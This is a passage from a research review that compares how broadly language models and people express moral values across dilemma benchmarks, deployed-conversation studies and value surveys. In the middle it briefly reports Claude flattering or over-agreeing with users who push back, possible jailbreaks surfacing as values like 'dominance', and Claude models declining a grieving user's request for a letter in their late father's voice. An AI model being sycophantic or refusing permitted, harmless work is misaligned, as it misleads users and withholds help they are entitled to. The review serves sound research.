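Machidon and colleagues conclude that the models responded to the theft and not to the question about the toll. The example is not quite conclusive, because theft is wrong and a judge could reasonably take "morally wrong" to describe what the driver did. Another item supports their reading better. A speaker says they don't need to walk the dog soon because they walked him yesterday. All the annotators labelled this excuse irrelevant. Several models labelled it morally wrong, even though walking a dog isn't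 immoral.

This difference may also have affected the counts of principles, because judges marked principles on an excuse item only if they had treated it as a moral case. An annotator who called the toll excuse irrelevant would have marked none, while a model that called it morally wrong could have marked justice or harm. The counts for people and models therefore come partly from different items, which may explain some of the gap in how often they cited promises. People also cited promise-keeping more often than models did on the everyday items, which do not have this problem.

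### Whether the models' range was narrower

Machidon and colleagues describe the models as having "a narrower and differently weighted moral vocabulary". Their figures clearly support "differently weighted", but the evidence for "narrower" is mixed. On everyday wrongdoing, harm was the most common principle for both people and frontier models, but it made up 41.3% of people's mentions and only 34.7% of the models', so people were more concentrated by that measure.

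The inverse Simpson index allows a fuller comparison. It measures the effective number of options, giving extra weight to the common ones. The figures below are new calculations from the published shares. Some are ranges because the shares of the less common options are not published.

| What they chose | People's most common option | Frontier models' most common option | Effective number, people | Effective number, frontier models |
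|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday wrongdoing | Harm, 41.3% | Harm, 34.7% | 2.7 to 4.4 | 3.2 to 4.9 |
| How the excuse relates to the duty | Irrelevant, 37.9% | Morally wrong, 57.0% | 2.9 to 3.7 | 2.0 to 2.6 |
| Reason about justice | Deserved, 52.0% | Not deserved, 46.0% | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The models were clearly more concentrated than people only in choosing how an excuse related to a duty. The four options for that choice describe the structure of the case, not moral values. The ten principles are the closest match to values, and for these the ranges for people and models overlap, with the models' range slightly higher.

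The models overlapped much more than people did, and a shared preference for a few principles cannot explain why. If each judge marked one principle at random, in proportion to their group's overall shares, two people would choose the same one 22% to 37% of the time and two frontier models 21% to 31% of the time. The models tended to pick the same principles for the same items. Someone who consults a second model may therefore get much the same reasons as from the first, even if models as a group use the whole list about as evenly as people do.

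Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, also found that models justify their choices in similar ways, but they measured stages of moral development rather than values. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Another model then assigned each answer to one of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages, which run from avoiding punishment, through obeying laws and social rules, to appealing to rights and universal principles. The two highest stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers, and the average stage varied only from 5.28 to 5.61 across the dilemmas.

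The researchers estimate that only about 20% of people's reasoning is at those two stages. Using the measure based on entropy, their percentages imply an effective number of about 2.9 stages for models and 4.2 for people. However, the human percentages are rough norms from earlier literature, not results from people answering the same six dilemmas. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that the highest stages resemble what companies train models to say, and that the models doing the scoring may give that style higher scores. Even if the stages are right, two answers at the same stage could appeal to different values, such as honesty and property rights. The study is therefore some evidence that models argue in a uniform style, but it cannot show whether they draw on fewer values.

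The Defining Issues Test, an older psychological test based on Kohlberg's theory, would reduce the effect of writing style because respondents rate 12 ready-made considerations for each dilemma. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) gave the test to the model DeepSeek-R1. But the test measures a respondent's level of moral development, so it would not settle how widely models range over moral values compared with people either.

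### What a model says by default and what it can say

When a model explains its verdict in a few sentences, it shows which reasons it gives by default, but it may be able to give many others if asked. A dispute over the benchmark MoReBench bears on how much these two sets of reasons differ.

For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write marking criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each of the 23,018 criteria names something that a good analysis should include or avoid. The researchers asked models to provide "reasoning and decision" for each dilemma, without asking them to cover every consideration. Another model then checked the text that each model wrote while working towards its answer, or a summary where the full text was not available, against the criteria. On average, these texts met 53% of the criteria for identifying relevant considerations.

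Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this method underestimates the models. They gave models the same task as the experts, writing a rubric of at least 20 criteria for a dilemma, and had another model check how many of the experts' criteria each rubric included. On 100 dilemmas, the rubrics by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the experts' criteria, weighted by importance. The same models' ordinary answers scored only 68.2 to 71.9 out of 100 against the experts' rubrics.

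If this is right, a model that mentions only a few values in its rationales may still have the others. The models in the Reddit study were told to be concise, so the study measured which values they express by default when asked to be brief. Those defaults still matter, because a user who asks about a quarrel and gets one short reply does not see the considerations that a longer reply would have included.

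The size of the improvement is less certain, because Zhu and Lazar changed both the task and the scoring. The judging model originally checked whether an answer met a criterion, but in the new test it checked whether a rubric contained the criterion's underlying point, which may be easier. The small model Mistral 7B captured 85.7% of the experts' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Zhu and Lazar take results like this to mean that even small models can identify most of the relevant considerations. But generic criteria about stakeholders and consequences may match almost any rubric. Zhu and Lazar could test this by checking how many of the experts' points appear in a model's rubric for an unrelated dilemma.

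They also found a much less favourable result when they compared the criteria by embedding across all 500 public dilemmas: 46.5% of the experts' distinct points had no close counterpart in the models' rubrics. They rightly warn that embeddings are a crude way to compare moral points. The true share of experts' points that models can supply may lie between the two results.

On 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the experts, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points found only in the models' rubrics and 2,542 found only in the experts'. But many of the models' extra points concern how to reason, for example that an answer should connect its reasoning to its conclusion or admit uncertainty.

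| Kind of point | Only in experts' rubrics | Only in models' rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 | 878 |
| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 | 397 |
| Obligations of a role | 176 | 173 |
| Practical wisdom or framing | 542 | 2,559 |
| Humility about what one knows | 285 | 829 |

The first three kinds, which are the closest to moral values, together give 1,448 points for the models and 1,330 for the experts, a ratio of only 1.09. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the models' extra content may not count as substantive moral considerations. On this evidence, models asked for a full list come up with about as many additional moral reasons as experts do, whereas the gap on Reddit was large.

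### Specific reasons and general ones

Zhu and Lazar also blame the wording of the experts' rubrics for the models' low scores. The experts were told that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 44% of the criteria as breaking this rule and rewrote them. With the rewritten criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

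Some of the original criteria seem too demanding. In a dilemma about taking a German shepherd to college, one expert's criterion required an answer to assess "honestly" whether a small dormitory room was both suitable and humane for a large dog. GPT-5.4's answer failed that criterion but passed a model-written one about whether campus life would suit the dog. Even among the pairs of criteria closest in meaning, models passed their own versions 93.1% of the time and the experts' versions 89.1%. That four-point gap is probably a better estimate of the effect of wording than the 18.4-point rise after the rewrite, because the rewrite often changed the content too.

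For example, one expert wanted an answer to mention the bad precedent a patient would set by regularly ignoring their therapist's advice. The rewritten criterion requires only that the answer address the importance of the therapist's recommendation and the patient's reasons for hesitating. It omits the expert's original reason, and nearly any sensible answer would meet it. The rewriting may make the benchmark a fairer test of competence, since a good answer need not mention every possible argument. But it makes the benchmark less useful for studying range, because the reasons that only some people think of make a group's range wide. The experts' criteria failed the generality rule more often than the models' did, which may mean that the experts wrote worse criteria or that they thought of more particular reasons.

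It is also unclear how well people would do on the original task. Chiu and colleagues collected a small human comparison for the open-ended answers, although Zhu and Lazar say there is none. Experts wrote answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas, and their best answers averaged 0.53 or 0.55, depending on which conclusion they had to defend. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, as the paper's description implies, the experts did worse than the frontier models Zhu and Lazar tested. But the paper's formula gives scores from −1 to 1, and on that scale the experts satisfied about 77% of the weighted criteria and did slightly better than the models.

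In a fair comparison, people and models would both briefly explain their verdict on each dilemma and then list every consideration they can think of. The commenter who wrote only "it's your money" might list a dozen more reasons if asked. Comparing a commenter's one line with a model's full rubric would exaggerate the model's range, and comparing an expert's rubric with a model's short answer would understate it.

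## Values in deployed conversations

Dilemmas show how a model responds when asked for a moral verdict, but people seldom use chatbots this way. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), only about 6% of a large sample of conversations with Claude sought advice on a personal decision, such as whether to take a job. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) checked 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and found that only 25% of the requests for personal advice involved a conflict between values.

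A model's responses can also express values when nobody has asked for a moral judgement. If a user complains that their job doesn't suit them, a model might suggest reshaping the role, which favours personal agency, or using it to learn new skills, which favours professional growth. Researchers have to analyse real conversations to find out which values models' responses favour in ordinary use.

### What Claude and its users valued

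Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied the values expressed in real conversations by Claude, the model made by their employer, Anthropic. They took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A smaller Claude model rated how much subjective judgment each conversation required, and the researchers kept the 308,210 (44%) that required a lot. These include questions about software design as well as career changes.

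Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each conversation and named Claude's and the user's values in one to four words each. Huang and colleagues counted any normative consideration that seemed to shape a response, so "clarity" counts as a value even when it only concerns how to write a paragraph. To protect users' privacy, no researcher read the conversations, and the software discarded any value that appeared in only one or a few of them. That left 3,307 values for Claude and 2,483 for users. The table shows the ten most common values for Claude and for users, with the share of conversations in which each appeared.

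| Users' values | Conversations | Claude's values | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.8% | Helpfulness | 23.4% |
| Efficiency | 2.6% | Professionalism | 22.9% |
| Clarity | 2.2% | Transparency | 17.4% |
| Professionalism | 1.5% | Clarity | 16.6% |
| Directness | 1.5% | Thoroughness | 14.3% |
| Thoroughness | 1.5% | Efficiency | 6.6% |
| Clear communication | 1.4% | Technical excellence | 6.1% |
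| Accuracy | 1.4% | Authenticity | 6.0% |
| Simplicity | 1.3% | Analytical rigor | 5.5% |
| Precision | 1.0% | Accuracy | 5.3% |

Six reviewers checked the method on 80 other conversations, which users had submitted as feedback. They accepted the values it identified for Claude in 98.8% of cases and for users in 93.8%. The reviewers saw the extractor's answer and reasoning, and the researchers did not test whether different reviewers would agree. The check therefore shows that the values were plausible, but another careful reader might have named different ones.

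The extractor seems to have listed helpfulness inconsistently. Claude presumably tried to help in nearly all of these conversations, yet the extractor listed helpfulness in fewer than a quarter of them. The reviewers also struggled to separate ordinary from unusual helpfulness. The prompt included an instruction to look for places where the AI "helps the user achieve" their values, which may have encouraged the extractor to list helpfulness. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpful behaviour in its own conversations.

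### How concentrated the values are

The percentages in the table are shares of conversations, and one conversation can contain several values. To turn them into shares of mentions, they have to be divided by the average number of mentions per conversation, which was 4.0 for Claude. For its five most common values, this gives

$$\frac{23.4 + 22.9 + 17.4 + 16.6 + 14.3}{4.0} = \frac{94.6}{4.0} \approx 23.7\%$$

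This matches the "nearly 24%" that Huang and colleagues report. They give no equivalent figure for users, but users' top five values add up to 11.6% of conversations. With an average of 1.48 mentions per conversation, that is about 8% of mentions, so Claude's values look three times as concentrated as users'.

This assumes that the users' average of 1.48 values per conversation covers all conversations, including the 54.9% in which users expressed no value. If it covers only conversations in which users expressed a value, the average over all conversations is 0.67, and the users' top five values account for about 17% of their mentions. The top-ten shares would then be 31% for Claude and 27% for users, so they would hardly differ. This ambiguity barely affects Claude's figures, because Claude expressed at least one value in 98.6% of conversations.

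These shares cannot be compared with the models' top-ten share of 81.6% in the Reddit study, because Russo and colleagues grouped their phrases into 60 categories, while Huang and colleagues counted thousands of phrases separately. For example, "clarity" and "clear communication" are separate values on the users' list. Huang and colleagues also grouped Claude's values into a hierarchy, using the clustering method that Chen and colleagues later adopted, but the top-ten lists use the ungrouped values.

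Claude also expressed many rare values, including "filial piety" and "architectural clarity". About 2,480 values, three-quarters of the total, each occurred less than 0.04% of the time. If that percentage is a share of conversations, as in the table, each rare value appeared in at most about 120 conversations, and together they made up at most a quarter of all mentions. The five most common values therefore account for roughly as many mentions as the 2,480 rarest, or more.

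Claude expressed 3,307 distinct values and users expressed 2,483, but these counts aren't directly comparable. Claude's come from about 1.2 million mentions and the users' from at most 460,000, and larger samples turn up more values. The privacy rule adds to this bias, because a value that few users mentioned was more likely to fall below the cut-off.

### How values change with the task

Many of Claude's rarer values were tied to particular tasks. "Healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" came up disproportionately in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events, and "human agency" in discussions of the ethics of technology. Helpfulness, transparency and thoroughness varied least across tasks.

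To find these associations, Huang and colleagues compared how often a value appeared in a task with how often it would appear if values and tasks were unrelated. They used the adjusted Pearson residual:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{O_{ij} - E_{ij}}{\sqrt{E_{ij}(1-p_i)(1-p_j)}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the observed number of times value $i$ appears in task $j$, $E_{ij}$ is the expected number, and $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the overall shares of the value and the task. The researchers treated residuals above 4.33 as significant, setting the threshold high because they tested thousands of values. Historical accuracy had a residual of 24.55 for controversial events.

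A large residual is strong evidence that a value is associated with a task, but the value may still be uncommon in that task. Suppose that 3,000 of 300,000 conversations are about relationships, and that "healthy boundaries" appears in 300 conversations overall. We would expect it in three of the relationship conversations by chance. If it appears in 30, the residual is about 16, far above the threshold, yet it appears in only 1% of the relationship conversations.

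Some of this variation is inevitable because the tasks in Claude's conversations range from science fiction to software. Claude could favour different values in relationship advice and in history while giving everyone who asks about a relationship the same few reasons. The variation may therefore be compatible with the Reddit study, where models appeared to reuse the same values from one dilemma to the next. Comparing the values in many conversations about similar relationship problems would be a better test of range.

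### Why the comparison with users is weak

Huang and colleagues counted explicit and implicit values for Claude, but only explicit ones for users, to protect users' privacy. Someone planning a family reunion might say that they want to strengthen family bonds and mention that a campground costs less than a resort. The extractor would record "family bonds" but would not infer that the user cares about including poorer relatives. If Claude recommended the campground, the extractor could record a value that Claude never mentioned.

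In one of the paper's examples, a WildChat user wanted shorter titles for products such as a string of plastic chillies. The extractor listed helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence as the AI's values. When the researchers asked only for values the AI had stated, the answer was "none".

They also applied this stricter rule to Claude's conversations. The prominent values were then intellectual honesty (2.6%), harm prevention (0.9%) and epistemic humility (0.8%), far below the 23.4% for helpfulness in the main results. The stricter prompt also excluded ordinary politeness and professionalism, which the prompt for users did not, so the comparison is still uneven. But the result suggests that much of Claude's apparent concentration on a few values comes from conduct that would not have counted if a user had shown it.

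Claude and its users also have different roles. Claude is an assistant in every conversation, while users may be students, managers or novelists. A human assistant who answered 300,000 requests would probably also show helpfulness and professionalism more than any other values.

Claude's role can also make its range look wider, because it takes up values from users. When it supported a user's values, it expressed at least one of the same values about 20% of the time. Claude expressed authenticity in about 43% of the conversations where users did, compared with 6% of all conversations. The extractor could also attribute values to Claude based on text Claude wrote on request, such as "religious devotion" for a prayer. Some of the long tail of values therefore reflects the variety of users' requests.

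*Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026) compared debates written by models with matched human debates, so people and models had the same role. The models expressed a wider range of values within a single contribution, with an average entropy between 1.47 and 1.55, against 1.25 for people. If the study used natural logarithms, that is about 4.3 to 4.7 effective values for models and 3.5 for people. But the models scored higher on a measure of stability (0.92 to 0.95, against 0.83 for people), which suggests that their mix of values changed less during a debate. These results may not apply to advice, because debaters are trying to win.

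### Service values and moral values

Most of the values on Claude's top-ten list describe good service. Transparency and authenticity could be moral values, but thoroughness and technical excellence are mainly standards for good work. The users' list is similar. Even authenticity came up most often when people wanted marketing content, fiction or career materials, where it may often mean sounding genuine.

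Practical values made up 31.4% of mentions in Claude's hierarchy, and epistemic values, which concern knowledge and reasoning, made up 22.2%. Social values accounted for 21.4%, protective values for 13.9% and personal values for 11.1%. Most moral values probably belong to the last three groups, but those groups also include artistic expression and pleasure, so moral values may well make up less than half of mentions.

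Other researchers have also found mostly service values in deployed conversations. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) identified nine core values in conversations with a career-counselling chatbot, including truthfulness, courtesy, clarity and coherence. All nine are qualities that make a counsellor's answers good, and none is a reason to choose one career over another. *RAIL in the Wild* (2025), which reanalysed the data Huang and colleagues released, found that values connected with privacy, accountability and some aspects of fairness were underrepresented. The paper treats this as a possible weakness in Claude's ethics, but fairness has little bearing on most requests to edit a document or design software.

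Autonomy, the models' most common value in the Reddit study, is missing from Claude's top ten. This may be partly because few users asked for a moral verdict. The hierarchy also has separate entries for personal, patient, team and learner autonomy, so autonomy as a whole may be more common than any one entry suggests. Researchers could use the released data to merge such entries, remove the service values and recalculate how concentrated Claude's moral values are.

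### What real conversations add

Despite these problems, conversation records show some things that set dilemmas cannot, such as whether a model keeps to its values when a user argues back. A model that answers each dilemma only once gets no pushback. In the study of personal guidance, Anthropic found that Claude flattered users or agreed with them excessively in 18% of conversations where they pushed back, compared with 9% of those where they did not. Huang and colleagues found that Claude strongly resisted users' values in 3.0% of conversations, typically when people sought harmful or explicit content. Claude also stated its values openly more often when it resisted users or reframed their concerns.

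Large samples also reveal rare behaviour. In 308,210 conversations, Huang and colleagues found values such as "dominance" and "amorality", most of which appeared in about 0.01% of conversations, or roughly 30. They passed these cases to Anthropic's safety teams as possible jailbreaks, in which users get around a model's safeguards. Conversation records can also show how people ask for moral judgments. The coding scheme in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) covers users who repeatedly ask an AI "Am I a good person?" or treat its evaluations as more authoritative than their own.

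### Later models

The most direct follow-up is Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026. It covers 309,815 subjective conversations with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, divided equally among the three models and 20 languages. The researchers merged the 3,307 values into 339, and Claude marked each one as present or absent in every conversation. They then looked for groups of values that tended to appear together, and found four main axes:

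- deference or caution
- warmth or rigor
- depth or brevity
- candor or execution, meaning openness about uncertainty or a focus on polished results.

Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth and deference, while Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution and depth. These differences were small. The largest average lean by any model was 0.24 standard deviations, so conversations with the same model varied far more than the models' averages did. Claude also expressed more warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and more rigor in English and Russian, so two people who ask about the same business plan in different languages may get answers that emphasise different considerations.

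According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the four axes explain only about 15% of the variation that remains after accounting for the task, the topic and the user's values. The axes describe how values vary, so a value that Claude expressed in every conversation would not affect them, and the low percentage does not mean that Claude's range is wide. The post gives no measure of how concentrated Claude's values are compared with users'.

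Outside researchers have not filled this gap. In 2026, Anthropic let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each study about 250,000 conversations, but the groups looked at collaboration, users' feelings and productivity. Anthropic also warned that its analysis tool's results depend on how researchers word their questions, and that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations.

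Anthropic's newer data could support a better comparison than the 2025 study, because the researchers labeled users' values and Claude's by the same process. They could calculate the effective number of moral values for users and for Claude on a single task, such as relationship advice. To separate Claude's habits from the effects of its role as an assistant, they would also need people to answer the same requests.

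## Questionnaires and forced choices

Researchers can give people and models the same questionnaire or set of options, whereas they cannot easily repeat real conversations with a sample of people. In a questionnaire, respondents answer on a scale, for example by rating how important friends are in their lives. In a forced choice, they pick one of several options that stand for different values. In the tuition dilemma, the options might be paying for the brother's degree, which stands for family, and keeping the money, which stands for independence.

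Questionnaires and forced choices measure which values take priority, and how much models differ from people and from one another. They do not measure how many values appear in a text, because the researchers supply the values. Someone who fills in a questionnaire about ten values rates all ten, even if they would mention only two when explaining a decision. In a forced choice, a person who chooses to keep money reveals one preference, even if they weighed five other considerations first.

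### Models and nations in the same space

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. It put 242 of the survey's questions to each model in 625 contexts. Each context combined four kinds of pressure (economic hardship, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy), each at one of five levels.

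The researchers then turned each set of answers into ten scores, one for each of Schwartz's ten types of value. These scores placed each person at a point in a ten-dimensional space, and the people of each nation formed a cloud of points. Each model also formed a cloud, with one point for each context.

To measure the spread of a cloud, they used the trace of its covariance matrix. This matrix, written $\Sigma$, is a table with ten rows and ten columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each score, and the other cells show how far two scores rise and fall together. The trace is the sum of the diagonal:

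$$\text{tr}(\Sigma) = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_{10}^2$$

The trace equals the average squared distance of the points from the centre of the cloud. If every score has a standard deviation of 0.2, the trace is 10 × 0.04, or 0.4. If the standard deviations are half as large, it is 0.1. A small trace means that the points are close together, not that the members care about only a few values. A group whose members all score 0.9 on every value has a trace of zero, although each of them cares about all ten.

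For the distance between a model and a nation, the researchers used a measure that combines the positions of the two clouds with their size and shape:

$$W_2^2 = \lVert \mu_m - \mu_h \rVert^2 + d(\Sigma_m, \Sigma_h)$$

Here $\mu_m$ and $\mu_h$ are the centres of the model's and the nation's clouds, and $\Sigma_m$ and $\Sigma_h$ are their covariance matrices. The first term is the squared distance between the centres. The second term, $d$, is zero when the clouds have the same size, shape and orientation. If the model's answers never vary, $d$ equals the trace of $\Sigma_h$.

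The largest distance between any two nations was 0.484, and most models were farther than that from their nearest nation. The first term, a shift of the mean, accounted for about 91.9% of the squared distance, so the models differed from people mainly in which answers they favoured.

This percentage does not show that models' answers vary as much as people's, because a large shift of the mean makes any difference in spread look minor. Suppose that a nation's trace is 0.1 and that a model gives identical answers in every context, with its centre 1.0 away from the nation's. The squared distance is then 1.1, and the shift of the mean accounts for 91% of it.

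Part of the shift may come from how models use rating scales. According to *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), which compares Chinese and American models with people from both countries, a tendency to give higher or lower ratings on everything can create spurious differences. Researchers often correct for this by subtracting each respondent's average rating, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe no such correction. They sort the survey's respondents into five groups, one of which, with 24.4% of respondents, scored low on all ten values. Some of these people may simply have avoided the top of the scale.

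The ten scores also depend on how five language models labelled the survey questions. All five labelled the question about the importance of friends as a measure of stimulation and conformity, though benevolence seems a much better fit. The researchers treat a unanimous vote as a sign of high confidence, but Machidon and colleagues found that frontier models often agree with one another on reasons that people do not choose.

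Comparing models with nations also makes the models look more unusual than they may be, because a nation's average leaves out most of the variety among its citizens. The researchers report an average distance of 0.527 between people, more than the largest distance between nations. For one person with fixed answers, $W_2$ is that person's root-mean-square distance from everyone in the population. The typical person would therefore also be more than 0.484 from the world's population.

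### How much the models' answers varied

Zhang, Chen and colleagues write that the models' spread is smaller than that of any nation. But they also report that only 11 of 21 representative models had a smaller trace than the least varied nation, so by that measure the other ten must have varied at least as much.

The published table gives the size of an ellipse around each model's cloud instead of the traces. The ellipses were drawn after software had flattened the ten dimensions into a two-dimensional map. Such maps distort distances, so the ellipses are only a rough guide. Some of the models are listed below, with each centre's distance from the average of all the survey's respondents.

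| Model | Size of ellipse on the map | Distance from the human average |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 0.064 | 1.146 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.080 | 1.027 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.099 | 1.079 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.128 | 1.505 |
| GPT-5 | 0.150 | 0.974 |
| Hunyuan 7B | 0.181 | 0.410 |
| Doubao 1.5 | 0.221 | 0.536 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.453 | 0.643 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.480 | 0.608 |

The largest ellipse is 7.5 times the size of the smallest. The full table has 22 models, not 21, and the published average for closed models (0.159) matches the listed figures only without Claude Opus 4.6. Including it raises the average to 0.186.

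This table does not support the researchers' claim that larger models have more concentrated values. The closed models vary more on average than the smaller open ones (0.110), GPT-5 varies more than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the two Claude models from 2026 vary the most.

A nation's spread comes from differences between people, while a model's comes from the contexts the researchers chose, so milder contexts would have produced a smaller spread. The researchers also averaged each model's possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, which removes random variation that remains in a person's single set of answers. The comparison would be fairer if the same people answered in many of the 625 contexts.

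### Ten models with nearly the same profile

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used forced choices and found that models resembled one another far more than people did. The researchers collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. For each request, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 wrote actions to match Schwartz's ten values, and the researchers arranged these actions into five questions with four options each.

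In one example, a separated parent is upset that their three-year-old son will meet his father's new partner at her house, where there will be a bouncy castle. The parent can insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed, focus on the boy's enjoyment, or remind the father of family traditions.

The researchers put all 15,000 questions to nine models from American and Chinese companies, and a tenth of the questions to one more model, Grok 4. They calculated how often each model chose each value, which gave every model a profile of ten numbers. The correlation between any two models' profiles was 0.99 or 1.00. The researchers also recruited 55 people born and living in the United States, of whom 47 passed the attention checks. These participants answered a sample of the questions and a standard values questionnaire. Correlations between pairs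 of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98 across the two tasks.

People probably differ more than these models, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. Each person answered only about 107 scenario questions, so each value came up about 43 times, compared with about 6,000 times in the full set. If someone picks a value a quarter of the time it is offered, the standard error of that rate is 6.6 percentage points with 43 appearances and 0.6 points with 6,000. If a person's true rates for the ten values have a standard deviation of 10 points, chance alone would lower the average correlation between two people with identical values to about 0.7.

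When the researchers repeated some questions with the options in a different order, people gave the same answer only 69.4% of the time. The human range also covers 1,081 pairs, compared with 45 pairs of models, and a larger set is more likely to include extremes. Even so, chance is very unlikely to turn a true match into a correlation of −0.79. Huang, Qin and colleagues could measure the remaining difference by drawing 107 random questions for each model and recalculating the correlations.

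The models could also have made different choices despite the near-perfect correlations. Two models could each choose security 15% of the time, but on different dilemmas. To know how often they agree, researchers would have to compare their answers question by question.

The average profile of the 47 people correlated at 0.99 with the average profile of the models. This suggests that the models' priorities are close to those of the average participant, but it could also mean that some options were better advice than others. Reminding the father of family traditions seems unlikely to help the worried parent, and someone who cares deeply about tradition might still reject it. If the options representing tradition were often this weak, sensible people and models would avoid them. Researchers could check by asking people to rate each option as advice, without telling them which value it represents.

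### Declared and enacted values

The questionnaire in the same study contains 40 short descriptions of people, and respondents rate how much each person is like them. The models gave high ratings to self-direction, universalism and benevolence, and low ratings to power, achievement and tradition. Huang, Qin and colleagues subtracted each respondent's average rating from their individual ratings, which removes a tendency to rate everything highly.

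The values that models and people declared in their ratings correlated only weakly with the values they enacted in their choices, at 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. The researchers call this a knowledge–action gap. The small difference between the two correlations is weak evidence that models and people differ, because each was calculated from only ten values. If those ten are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for people's correlation runs from about −0.3 to 0.8.

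Respondents could be sincere in both tasks and still show this gap. If the options in a forced choice represent values poorly, the choices may not reflect what respondents value. Respondents can also rate both independence and kindness highly on a questionnaire, while a forced choice may require them to give one up. Researchers therefore should not assume that the survey profiles in *Do LLMs Have Values?* predict what models will recommend.

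### Which value wins

Chen and colleagues studied such conflicts directly. They gave their 5,728 Reddit dilemmas to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked each model to choose one of two options without explaining why. They compared the options by the four top headings of their value hierarchy: exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection. When they reversed the order of the options, about 92.5% of the choices stayed the same.

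For any two headings $i$ and $j$, the pairwise winning rate is

$$R_{ij} = \frac{\text{number of times the model chooses } i \text{ over } j}{\text{number of dilemmas in which } i \text{ and } j \text{ conflict}}$$

The global winning rate of $i$ is the average of its rates against the other three:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{3}\left(R_{ij} + R_{ik} + R_{il}\right)$$

For example, if growth wins 60% of its conflicts with security, 50% with achievement and 70% with connection, its global winning rate is 0.60. Each rival value counts equally, so the most common conflicts don't dominate the score, but a rival that appears in only a handful of dilemmas can affect the result as much as one that appears in hundreds.

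All three models chose connection least often and preferred growth to connection (p < 0.001 for each model). They also preferred growth to security, but the difference between growth and achievement was not statistically significant. They chose growth more often than connection on every forum, although for DeepSeek on the men's advice forum the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.10). The models chose security more often and growth less often on the women's advice forum than on the careers forum.

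Chen and colleagues suggest that chatbots could shift people's decisions towards self-development and away from their relationships. But they did not ask any people to choose between the same options, so nobody knows whether the models favour self-development more than people do. The preference may come partly from the dilemmas. People often ask strangers about a friendship because the friend has treated them badly, and in such cases keeping the friendship may be the worse option for almost anyone.

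### Where models disagree

The models in both forced-choice studies had similar priorities on average, but models can still respond very differently to particular requests. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* by generating more than 300,000 requests that put two values in conflict. They drew the values from the 3,307 in Anthropic's study of Claude's conversations. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for the company's board that promises a 50% saving on IT costs, with no caveats.

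Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI gave free-form answers to each request. Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each request, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and the researchers used a model to score every answer on that scale. They calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each of the two values and used the larger as their measure of disagreement. If the standard deviation is 1.5, at least two models must be three or more points apart.

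On more than 220,000 requests, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly, and on more than 70,000, most models diverged substantially. In one case, a user grieving for their father asked for a letter in his voice, with his nickname for them and his favourite sayings. Three Claude models declined, unlike most of the others.

Models from the same company often had similar preferences. Compared with the other models, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 more often expressed emotional depth, and OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency. Some models expressed certain values, such as business effectiveness, up to 4.5 times as often as others did.

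This is good evidence that models do not always resolve hard conflicts alike, but the figures overstate how much the models differ in ordinary use. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult and rewrote many of them so that the user pushed strongly for one side. They compared values only on requests that had already produced high disagreement. They also asked Claude 4 Opus to name each model's distinctive values, which leaves out the values they all shared.

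Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, also found marked differences between model families. They had 35 people and 12 models sort the same 140 moral statements by priority into nine columns. Each column held a fixed number of statements, from 8 at each end to 28 in the middle. The people's answers fell into three broad viewpoints, with 22 people emphasising empathy and protection, eight civic decency, and five liberty and accountability.

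Each model sorted the statements ten times at each of two temperatures, and some, including Qwen3-32B, produced almost the same order every time. How similar models appear depends partly on the level of detail, because their ten averages can match almost perfectly even if they order 140 statements differently or disagree about a particular request.

### What a ranking can say about breadth

Ranking values can reveal narrowness that counting the values in a text would miss. A model might mention family, fairness and autonomy in every answer about money but always recommend the option that most favours autonomy. Its rationales would look varied, even though its recommendations depended on only one value.

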